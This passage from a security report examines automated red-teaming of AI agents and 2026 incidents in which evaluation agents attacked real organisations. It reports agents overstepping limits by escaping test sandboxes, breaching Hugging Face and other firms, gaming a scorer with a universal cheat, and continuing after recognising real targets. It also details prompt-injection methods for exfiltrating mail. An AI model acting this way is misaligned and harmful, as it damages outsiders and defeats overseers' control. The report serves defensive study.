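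Contestants in the 2025 competition also used imitated reasoning, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in that analysis. Several people had therefore found it at about the same time as GPT-Red, perhaps because models that write out their reasoning had only recently become common.

Whether existing defences covered the attack matters more to a defender than whether it was the first of its kind. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that they didn't, because models that almost always ignored ordinary injected commands still followed the same commands when forged reasoning accompanied them. By that test, imitated reasoning was a new technique in 2025, or at least a new branch of prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues don't match it to an entry in ATLAS or an OWASP list. A team that classifies it as indirect prompt injection and considers that category already covered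 might never test for it.

Ye and colleagues also raise a problem for OpenAI's fix. They distinguish a model that correctly identifies where text comes from, which should resist even unfamiliar attacks, from one that has memorised what attacks look like. GPT-5.6 now resists about 96% of a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, up from 5% for GPT-5.1, but either ability could explain the improvement. OpenAI could investigate by running similar probes on GPT-5.6, but outsiders can't because they have no access to the model's internal states.

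### Where the attacker may write

In the second step of each training round, OpenAI's software chooses the insertion point. GPT-Red can change what it writes there, but it cannot look for another way in. If *E* is the set of entry points that the designers included and *A*(*e*) is the set of valid texts at entry point *e*, the whole search takes place among pairs

(*e*, *a*) with *e* ∈ *E* and *a* ∈ *A*(*e*)

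More computing power lets the attacker explore *A*(*e*) more thoroughly but does not enlarge *E*. GPT-Red can therefore find new techniques on a listed surface but cannot find a new surface.

In the case of EchoLeak, GPT-Red might well have written an e-mail that got past Copilot's classifier, since it is good at finding wording that works. But it would have needed an environment containing the employee's browser, the list of allowed domains and a faithful copy of a Teams service to discover that the service would relay data to an outside server. Someone would have had to suspect that these parts mattered before building them in. The one-click attack on OpenClaw would have been even harder for GPT-Red to find, because it didn't involve sending the model any text.

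The environments cover many entry points. OpenAI builds them from the tasks it already uses to train models for ordinary work, so they include websites, e-mails, calendar entries, code files and the output of arbitrary tools. When OpenAI trains its models to use a new kind of tool, it can turn those tasks into attack environments too. This is a good way to cover every input the company knows about. But if the company has overlooked an input, such as the description of an add-on, the environments will probably omit it.

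The check for invalid attacks may hide some findings for the same reason. The check is sensible because an attacker that could rewrite any part of the defender's session would win without revealing anything useful. Wallace and colleagues allow changes to one tool response or to a set of unprivileged files, but never to privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. This rule makes sense only if real attackers can't write to such files. But HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw put instructions into the agent's future system prompts, which its owner would surely have considered privileged. A red team using a system like GPT-Red could keep the rejected attacks and periodically ask the product's engineers whether each one is really impossible.

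Wallace and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit in a footnote to the comparison with human attackers, where they write that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. OpenAI also gives GPT-Red attacks that people have devised and asks it to find all the variations. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. If the argument about insertion points is right, people should spend less time on the wording of attacks and more on looking for unlisted ways into the system.

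### Attacks through images

GPT-Red's work with images partly tests this argument. Its first environments contained only text. OpenAI then added others in which the attacker could use an image generator and had to submit a picture. In some, an agent would see the picture in a screenshot of a web page, where it filled a fixed region such as an advertising banner or a comment. In others, the picture accompanied a search result or replaced a document, and the attacker had to preserve the facts the agent needed for its task.

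Once GPT-Red could attack through images, it did so inventively. For a task involving a coffee purchase, it produced a realistic receipt in the shop's style that included a web address for sending out stolen data among the other details. GPT-Red designed the receipt, but people had chosen images as an entry point. Microsoft's red team had published an attack in January 2025 that placed a request over an image, so this attack surface was already public.

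This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI never let the attacker look for the channel by itself. A stricter test would give an attacker a complete working agent, without specifying an insertion point, and see whether it discovered that the agent could read pictures. The ten data-theft tasks were slightly closer to this test because GPT-Red could choose which task to attack next, but OpenAI had still prepared the scenarios.

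GPT-Red also remains weaker with images than with text, and it is not very good at attacks that need a long exchange with the target. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training in both areas. More training may well fix these weaknesses, but it would not give the attacker an entry point that the environments lack.

### From findings to training data and release tests

A red team usually hands its findings to a product team, which repairs them one at a time. OpenAI instead used GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, which rewarded the model for resisting them. One training run can improve resistance to thousands of attack variations, and every product that uses the new model benefits. However, training lowers the probability of failure without eliminating the vulnerability. After Microsoft changed Copilot's link filter, it could check that the filter blocked the form of link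 it had previously missed, whereas OpenAI can only report how often a given model resisted a given set of attacks.

The attacks also became tests for new releases. In a document on its August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists prompt injection alongside jailbreaks under robustness. Regular tests can reveal whether a later version is less resistant, which a single test before launch cannot. OpenAI also reports that it used jailbreaks found through "intensive automated red-teaming" to improve GPT-5.6's safety classifiers, which sit outside the model, though it doesn't name GPT-Red as the source.

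Testing a model with the same attacker it trained against may understate how often it fails. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red. GPT-Red could still adapt during the test by querying GPT-5.6, but it hadn't trained against that model. OpenAI plans stronger versions of GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6's failure rate may well rise when it is tested against them.

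OpenAI's assets now also include GPT-Red, a model that specialises in breaking other models. OpenAI keeps it internal and separate from its products, which is prudent but means outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. They would need to train their own attacker, and few organisations could afford to do so on this scale.

All the published success rates for GPT-Red come from OpenAI, and no independent replication appears to be public. Ye and colleagues do provide independent evidence that imitated reasoning worked on several earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Researchers without access to GPT-Red could still test OpenAI's claims about the defender, GPT-5.6, by attacking it with other automated methods or in a new competition.

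It is also unclear how far the gains have carried over to later models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. That comparison covers users who ask for something harmful, so it doesn't show how Astra handles instructions hidden in a web page. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Likewise, a low success rate for GPT-Red's attacks does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

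## Security evaluations that reached real organisations in 2026

GPT-Red could write only at the insertion points that OpenAI's software selected. Evaluations of a model's hacking ability give the model much more freedom. The developer, or a firm it hires, places an agent in a simulated network, gives it a goal such as finding a hidden piece of data, and lets it choose the method. The testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in the released product, because they want to measure the most the model can do. With those filters off, the test environment has to protect everyone else's computers from the agent.

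Between January and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations from test environments run by OpenAI, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and by a supplier to several developers. The testers had set out to study the models, but they also learned that an AI developer's attack surface includes its test environments, the suppliers who build them and the network links that serve them.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

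OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and could contact outside servers. On 8 July, agents used this service to get onto the internet and look for answers to their test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, seemed a likely place to find them.

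Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They used a customer's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, though agents in other runs gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

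The test contributed to the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's evaluations. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for answers elsewhere, which a test designer might overlook by assuming that it only lowers every model's score equally.

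OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The repair had dealt with one way of misusing the service, but the test environment still depended on a service with outside connections.

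Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that they developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

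OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May, June and early July came before that week, so the public account of them depends mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. METR has since set out what a fuller inquiry would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

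### One supplier, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to intrusions at three organisations. All six used environments from Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several leading developers. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

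Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

| Claude model | What it reached | What it did when signs of a real target appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | Third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Credentials and a production database at a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
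| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database | Continued, describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The later assessment reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July account does not mention.

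Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a fictional company's name matches a real one, but overlooked a little-known domain. It traces the issue to a single scenario and says that all the later disclosures by its customers concern the same problem. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, in which each of the three incidents had a different scenario. The open internet connection is a more likely common cause, and Irregular itself attributes most of the issues to controls on internet access.

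Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The evidence on Meta is thin. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, describes an attempted attack that caused no damage. Irregular confirms that a few customers were involved but does not name them.

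Such failures are rare enough for ordinary checks to miss. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If a reviewer had read a random 10% of these runs, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The reviewer would also have had to distinguish attacks on real systems from the simulated attacks that the transcripts were supposed to contain. Irregular reports that the models usually left the simulation only after hundreds of steps.

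### UK AISI's deliberate connection

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran a challenge 122 times in total, across seven models, in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

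In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this was only because individuals were vigilant.

On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within about an hour. By then, the activity had been going on for up to three days. UK AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

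### Announced changes and the evidence for them

| Organisation | Main changes announced | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped ExploitGym and all use of the internal model mainly responsible; removed the package service from the research environment; added layers of isolation and monitoring | JFrog, which makes the package software, worked with OpenAI to validate patches |
| Anthropic | Paused some evaluations and training; added software that blocks escape attempts; set rules for outside testers | METR has agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks |
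| Irregular | Disabled the scenario; expanded manual review; set up a team to challenge its own assumptions | None reported |
| UK AISI | Planned tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable | It intends to have METR review the incident |

The outside checks cover very little of what the organisations promised. A validated patch shows that one flaw is gone, and METR's inquiries mainly concern how the models behaved. To verify the new containment, somebody independent would have to attack the rebuilt environments. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to use their own models to do this, which should find many flaws but leaves each company judging its own work.

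The companies have published some tests of their new defences. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic's live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. In a simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, which is still too often to safely rely on them to stop themselves.

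Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August, it had resumed them and most of the training it had paused, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the network is closed and the task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

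Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security drive that began in April, not in response to these incidents. The company admits that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, and it has corrected its first account of the incidents. In July it called them "closer to" an operational failure because Claude had described the real internet as a simulation. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the models were reckless. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

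### Configuration errors or a new surface?

Evidence from both Irregular and Anthropic suggests that these incidents were simple configuration errors. The open connection was a mistake, the models used basic methods against weakly protected systems, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Laboratories that study computer viruses have isolated their samples for decades. If this view is right, the remedy is to close the connection and check that it stays closed.

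That explanation fits Irregular's environment best. UK AISI chose to open its connection, and OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. The Cloud Security Alliance treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as different kinds of failure, one of operations and one of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), that need largely different fixes. Anthropic's later findings make the division less clear, because a configuration error gave its models the opportunity to attack, but their own behaviour led them to take it.

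There were also fewer independent failures than disclosures, because Irregular's customers shared it as a supplier. The cases come from three sets of test environments, at OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI. Three is too few to estimate how common the problem is, but all three had the same weakness. Each environment contained a capable attacker with its usual filters off and a possible route to other people's systems.

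Developers had underestimated this risk partly because of how they valued the test environment. Anthropic observes that a test range containing only fictional companies may look low-risk, since nothing in it is real. Such a range would rank near the bottom of a list of assets ordered by what an intruder could steal, but near the top if the list were ordered by the damage that could start there. The individual network weaknesses were new instances of old problems, but the test environment was a new attack surface for AI developers because they had not counted it as a place where attacks could start when they assessed their own security.

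The catalogues were only partly helpful. ATLAS had included Escape to Host since February, and OWASP's agentic list had a category for rogue agents. But following all the advice on escapes would still have left a developer exposed at Irregular and UK AISI, where the agents did not need to escape. Neither entry identifies the owner's test environment as the source of an attack on outsiders, and it is unclear whether MITRE or OWASP has added an entry that does since July.

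Such an entry would fit awkwardly into ATLAS, because in these incidents the testers themselves had started the agents and told them to attack something. The OECD's monitor recorded the Irregular cases within days, but it lists events rather than techniques, so developers cannot use it to work out which connections to test. At least one commercial tester, SRLabs, has moved faster and now includes evaluation harnesses and training infrastructure in the scope of its security tests. It warns that a sandbox without internet access may still reach an internal package registry that is connected to the internet.

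## From a finding to a changed security posture

After repairing a flaw, an owner still has to look for the condition that made it dangerous, as OpenAI learned from its package service. The example of the e-mail assistant illustrates the whole process. Its company, finding and test results are invented, but the scoring formula is OWASP's.

### An automatic reply that leaks data

A company's red team sends an employee an e-mail about holiday cover. Mixed in with ordinary sentences, the e-mail includes a request that the automatic reply list the senders and subjects of the week's mail, so that colleagues can follow up. The employee asks the AI assistant to deal with the message, and the assistant changes the automatic reply. The red team then sends a blank e-mail, and the mail server replies with the list.

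The company requires the user to confirm every message that the assistant sends, but the mail server sent this automatic reply, so no confirmation appeared. An attacker could also have used the reply to give false bank details to every customer who wrote that week.

The team repeats the attack in 40 fresh sessions and succeeds in 12, an attack success rate of 30% per attempt, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 47%. The team records the model's version, the assistant's instructions, its permissions and the contents of its memory, because a change to any of these could alter the rate. It also varies one condition at a time. The attack works equally well when the e-mail is about a conference, but never works when the employee asks only for a summary.

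The team should also record how long the attacker could keep trying. In Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models, attacks spread over a long conversation succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026). A Cisco researcher recommends tracking resistance to such attacks as a separate metric. The holiday e-mail had only one chance per session, so 30% may understate what an attacker could achieve over a longer exchange.

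### Novelty, and other systems at risk

Two ATLAS entries, indirect prompt injection and exfiltration via an agent's tools, cover most of the attack. In February 2026, MITRE recommended human approval as a defense against the second. Requiring approval for every tool call would have stopped the attack, but the company required it only for sending. Although the finding is a new instance of known techniques, it showed that data could leave by a route the company had not listed. Whether a finding is new to the catalogues is therefore a poor guide to how much the owner has to change.

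To find other systems at risk, the team writes down why the attack worked as well as the text of the e-mail. An agent that reads outsiders' text could change a setting that other software later acted on. The company searches for every agent that fits this description and finds two:

- A scheduling assistant can edit the public page on which customers book meetings.
- A help-desk agent can edit the standard answers that the company sends to customers.

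A search for "automatic reply" would have found neither. Many companies couldn't do the broader search because they have no list of their agents and permissions. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned security consultancy's client work, reports that AI projects generally have no registers of applications and their connections.

### What CVSS measures

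The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw and how much harm a successful attack does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

Under version 4.0, the team gives these answers for the automatic reply:

- The attacker works over the network and needs no account.
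- Complexity is high, because the e-mail has to get past a filter for prompt injections.
- The attack needs no special conditions in the installation.
- The user has to take an active part by asking the assistant to deal with the message.
- The loss of confidentiality and integrity is high, with no loss of availability and no effect on other systems.

These answers give a score of 7.4, in the "high" band. OWASP gives the same answers and score for an attacker who uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive.

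CVSS has no field for an attack success rate. Its fields for complexity and special conditions allow two values each, so an attack that works 5% of the time can get the same score as one that works 50% of the time. The difference matters when an attacker can write to many people. If an attack works 30% of the time and ten employees each ask the assistant to deal with the attacker's e-mail, the chance of at least one success is about 97%.

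The harm also depends on what the agent is allowed to do, which varies between customers of the same product. CVSS lets owners adjust a score for their own installation. But an agent's permissions may change whenever a user connects another account, and a new model may change the attack's success rate, so last month's score may no longer be accurate.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for features that could make the harm worse. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. Such a flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent might read the database, interpret the contents and e-mail them to a competitor.

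Let *B* be the CVSS base score and *F* the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier *T* is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor *M* is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Then

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

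The team scores the assistant as follows:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It changes live mailbox settings without confirmation |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and write, but only within the mailbox |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Ordinary sentences directly cause tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts on mail but on few other signals |
| Unpredictability | 1.0 | The same e-mail succeeds in some sessions and fails in others |
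| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its tool calls but not why it made them |
| Persistence | 1.0 | Its memory lasts between sessions |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always acts for the same user |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own instructions or tools |
| **Total** | **5.5** | |

Before the test, the company would have scored autonomy at 0, because it believed that a person approved everything that mattered. The team has a working demonstration, so *T* is 0.97. The filter failed and the confirmation step didn't apply, so the team uses OWASP's default *M* of 1.00:

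uplift = (10 − 7.4) × 0.55 × 0.97 ≈ 1.39

AIVSS = (7.4 + 1.39) × 1.00 ≈ 8.8

The result is high, just below the critical band, which starts at 9.0. The choice of *M* matters more than any single factor. An assessor who counted the filter as a partial defence would get 7.3, slightly less than the CVSS score alone. OWASP allows a lower *M* only when the owner can show that the defence works, so a company should base *M* on a retest.

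AIVSS accounts for permissions but not for the attack success rate. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score, so an assistant could score lower if the e-mail attack worked every time than if it worked 30% of the time. The score also can't show that a flaw has been fixed. Even with every factor at 0 and strong defences, a base score of 7.4 gives 7.4 × 0.67, or about 5.0. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments.

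The system may also rank problems poorly. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores cover all four bands, from low to critical, whereas after the uplift seven are critical and three are high. All ten examples assume weak defences, but that is the default, and an owner who accepts it will end up with a long list of urgent findings.

OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band. It also recommends restricting the agent, instead of patching the underlying flaw, when the uplift is much larger than the base score. The automatic reply would not meet that condition because its high base score leaves little room for uplift, even though restricting the agent is the right repair. The company should record the success rate, the number of attempts and the agent's permissions next to the score.

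### Changing a control and testing it again

The head of mail services owns the finding, because her staff control what the assistant's account may do. Improving the filter, or instructing the assistant never to reveal mail in an automatic reply, would depend on a model recognising the attack. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports that the company's red team regularly defeated such instructions, including when a second model checked the first. NVIDIA recommends fixed limits that the agent cannot change. Her company therefore sets the mail server to refuse any attempt by the assistant to set an automatic reply.

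For the first retest, the company gives the testers full details of the repair. They get the assistant to add the data to the employee's email signature, so it goes out at the bottom of every message she writes. The company had blocked changes to one setting but left the others vulnerable in the same way. It now withdraws the assistant's permission to change any mailbox setting.

In a second retest, the team sends the original e-mail 40 times and adapted versions 200 times, and none of the attacks work. The team also checks directly that the server refuses the assistant's requests. This check is stronger evidence than the 240 failed e-mails because the server's refusal doesn't depend on the wording of the attack.

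The original e-mail and the best variants become a regression test, which the company runs after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. The test checks whether any setting has changed, regardless of what the assistant says. Some of this work may become easier to share. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of models, and a plan to release the code.

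The company's detection rule is based on Mandiant's advice to look for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. It raises an alert when the assistant reads outside mail and then tries to change a setting. Before the repair, the rule would have flagged many employees who were preparing for a holiday. Few legitimate requests should trigger it now, because the server refuses all such changes and the assistant no longer offers them. The security team also searches old logs for the same sequence, in case somebody used the attack before the testers did.

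The risk register, the company's list of known risks and the people responsible for them, changes in several places:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Mail and stored facts | Mail, stored facts and mailbox settings |
| Ways out | Sent messages, and images or links in answers | The same, plus automatic replies, signatures and forwarding rules |
| Control | The user confirms every message that the assistant sends | The same, and the server refuses all changes to settings |
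| Evidence | One test of the confirmation step | 12 successes in 40 before the repair, none in 240 after it |
| Severity | Low | 8.8 when found; the fixed route is closed |
| Owner | The IT department | The head of mail services |
| Accepted risk | A hostile e-mail may distort a summary | The same, and the assistant may suggest harmful text that a user pastes into a setting |
| Related systems | None listed | The scheduling assistant is repaired; the help-desk agent is offline until its repair |
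| Next review | In a year | After any change to the model, tools or permissions |

A company that recorded only the repair would update only the row for controls. The longer list of exits will probably be more useful, because the next team can start from it.

### When every finding gets an existing label

Mapping a finding to ATLAS or an OWASP list helps other people understand it but can hide what is unusual about it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a system from the security company Dreadnode that does the mapping automatically. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language. An agent then chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the tests and produces a report.

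In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, the system ran 674 attacks aimed at 68 harmful goals in about three hours, without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, which matches the 573 findings. But only 421 attacks ended in full or partial compliance. The other 152 findings equal the number the system rated as low severity, so the 85% apparently includes 152 refusals. Without them, the rate would be about 62%. The same model also wrote the attacks and judged the results, which is another reason to treat the reported rate with caution.

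The system labels each finding using its goal category and the type of attack:

labels = *g*(goal category, attack type)

Since *g* can return only identifiers from existing catalogues, an unlisted technique can't appear in its output. The trial's published mapping contains five labels across four frameworks, for findings ranging from ransomware to a job advertisement with gendered language. If the system tested the automatic reply, it would probably file the result under prompt injection and tool misuse. Both labels would be correct, but neither would show that the mail server completed the leak after the assistant had finished.

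Operators can review a finding and change its type or severity, but Dheekonda and colleagues don't describe a way to report that no label fits. They do acknowledge that no fixed catalogue of attacks can be complete. Automatic labels save a lot of clerical work, and a company that needs evidence for an auditor may want them.

A simple remedy is to add an "unmapped" field to the record, alongside the system, actor, weakness and impact that Microsoft's red team already writes down. A person should use this field to describe any part of the attack that no catalogue entry covers. They can write "nothing" if they also name the catalogue release they checked.

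A tester who did not make the finding should review the field with an engineer who runs the affected system. The finder may want credit for something new, and a busy analyst may want to close the record. The engineer can judge whether existing advice would have stopped the attack. Both reviewers should check the field again after each new ATLAS release.

### Why a full coverage map doesn't show safety

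Some teams colour each technique in a catalogue green once they have tested it. The invented company could have coloured "exfiltration through tools" green before the holiday e-mail arrived. Its testers had told the assistant to send data to a stranger, and the confirmation step had stopped it. The test was sound, but it covered only one of several tools.

A map of single techniques also omits combinations. The 101 techniques in the May 2026 version of ATLAS form 5,050 pairs. Many of those pairs make no sense, but EchoLeak worked only because it combined several weaknesses. Research on attackers also suggests that combinations matter. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misuse related to hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they question whether the range of techniques attackers use is a good measure of the risk they pose, and Anthropic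 concludes that skill in coordinating an attack now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

The map omits techniques that nobody has listed, and statistical estimates of how many remain unfound depend heavily on how testers define a class of attack. A map with every square filled is a useful record of the work done, but an owner would need to know that each test was thorough and the catalogue was complete before treating it as evidence of safety.

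### What red teams find inside companies

NVIDIA's red team assessed several agents over six months, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Most of them were connected to chat services. Where the team could exploit an agent, it usually met the same four failures:

| Failure | What it allowed | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| No access control | Any authorised person on the internal network could use an agent that held somebody else's credentials | Let only named users reach the agent, with no more rights than they have themselves |
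| Tools that can run any code | An attacker could hide commands in ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package | Avoid command-line tools, or isolate them |
| No limits on outgoing connections | Testers could control the agent's environment directly from outside | Block all destinations except those the task needs |
| Readable secrets | Testers could take passwords and access tokens, sometimes through the chat itself | Keep lasting secrets out of the agent's reach |

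The team also reports that agents were much harder to test when they ignored unauthorised users. Limits on outgoing connections forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. But those limits didn't protect secrets that the agent could read, because the testers gradually persuaded it to reveal them in conversation.

Mandiant's examples from 2025 are similar. In several tests, a chatbot that looked up order numbers passed a database command to the order system, which returned records it should have kept private. In another test, a chatbot handled a malicious script safely in its normal answers, but when testers asked it to summarise the application's log, a hidden browser ran the script. The testers then reached other cloud resources.

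Managers sometimes worried about threats that did not apply to their systems. Leaders at one client asked for defences against model theft and poisoned training data, although their application only called another company's model and held neither a model nor training data. Meanwhile, developers elsewhere had stored chatbot conversations in browser history. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Mandiant's consulting head, Jurgen Kutscher, also described an unencrypted connection between an AI system and a browser at a financial company.

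The September edition includes an assistant that managed a company's code. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that testers convinced the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for their own account on GitHub, a service that hosts code. The company had put GitHub on its list of approved domains, even though anyone can open an account there, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal code to the testers' account. EchoLeak's route through Teams exploited a similar mistake. A better rule would approve only the company's own accounts on a domain.

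Real attackers also combine old methods with new tools. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an attacker hijacked a developer's session with a coding assistant, which recommended a poisoned software package. The attacker then spread a worm, a program that copies itself, through about 100 internal code repositories. Poisoned packages are an old problem, but here a tool that the developer trusted recommended one.

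Both companies' findings suggest that many weaknesses in AI systems are old ones that an agent has made easier to reach. For years, outsiders might have been unable to reach a database flaw behind an internal form, until a public chatbot began passing text to the same database. This helps owners because the remedies for weak access control and exposed passwords are well known.

It is unclear how common the pattern is, because neither company reports how many systems it tested or how many had each weakness. Testers also recognise familiar flaws more easily than unfamiliar ones, so the old weaknesses may be over-represented.

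Commercial interests may affect the emphasis too. Mandiant sells assessments of AI systems and promotes them with its report, in which it calls regular testing a business imperative. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI, so it benefits if customers believe agents are safe enough to use with the right controls. It also recommends OpenShell, its own product for isolating agents. These interests are a reason to doubt the general claims about urgency and the choice of products more than the individual attacks, which both companies describe in some technical detail. The four main controls in NVIDIA's advice don't require an NVIDIA product.

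An article on Mondaq, a site for professional commentary, supports both companies. Testers of an unnamed consumer assistant gained full control of the environment behind it using only its normal chat window. The assistant's safety rules were in an ordinary text file that its own user account could edit, and the testers deleted them. The testers were also describing a service they sell, so they share the companies' commercial interest, but they worked on a different product and found the same reliance on instructions to the model.

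### How a finding leaves the organisation

Because the hypothetical company did not build its assistant, it should report the attack privately to the vendor, include the steps to reproduce it, and agree on a publication date. Other customers probably have the same default setting. The vendor may fix the setting or decline to treat it as a security problem, as OpenAI first did with Rehberger's report on false memories.

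If the vendor accepts that the product has a vulnerability, it can request a CVE, or assign one itself if it has that authority. A CVE lets other customers identify the flaw and track the fix. A CVE wouldn't suit a mistake in the company's own settings, since nobody else uses them.

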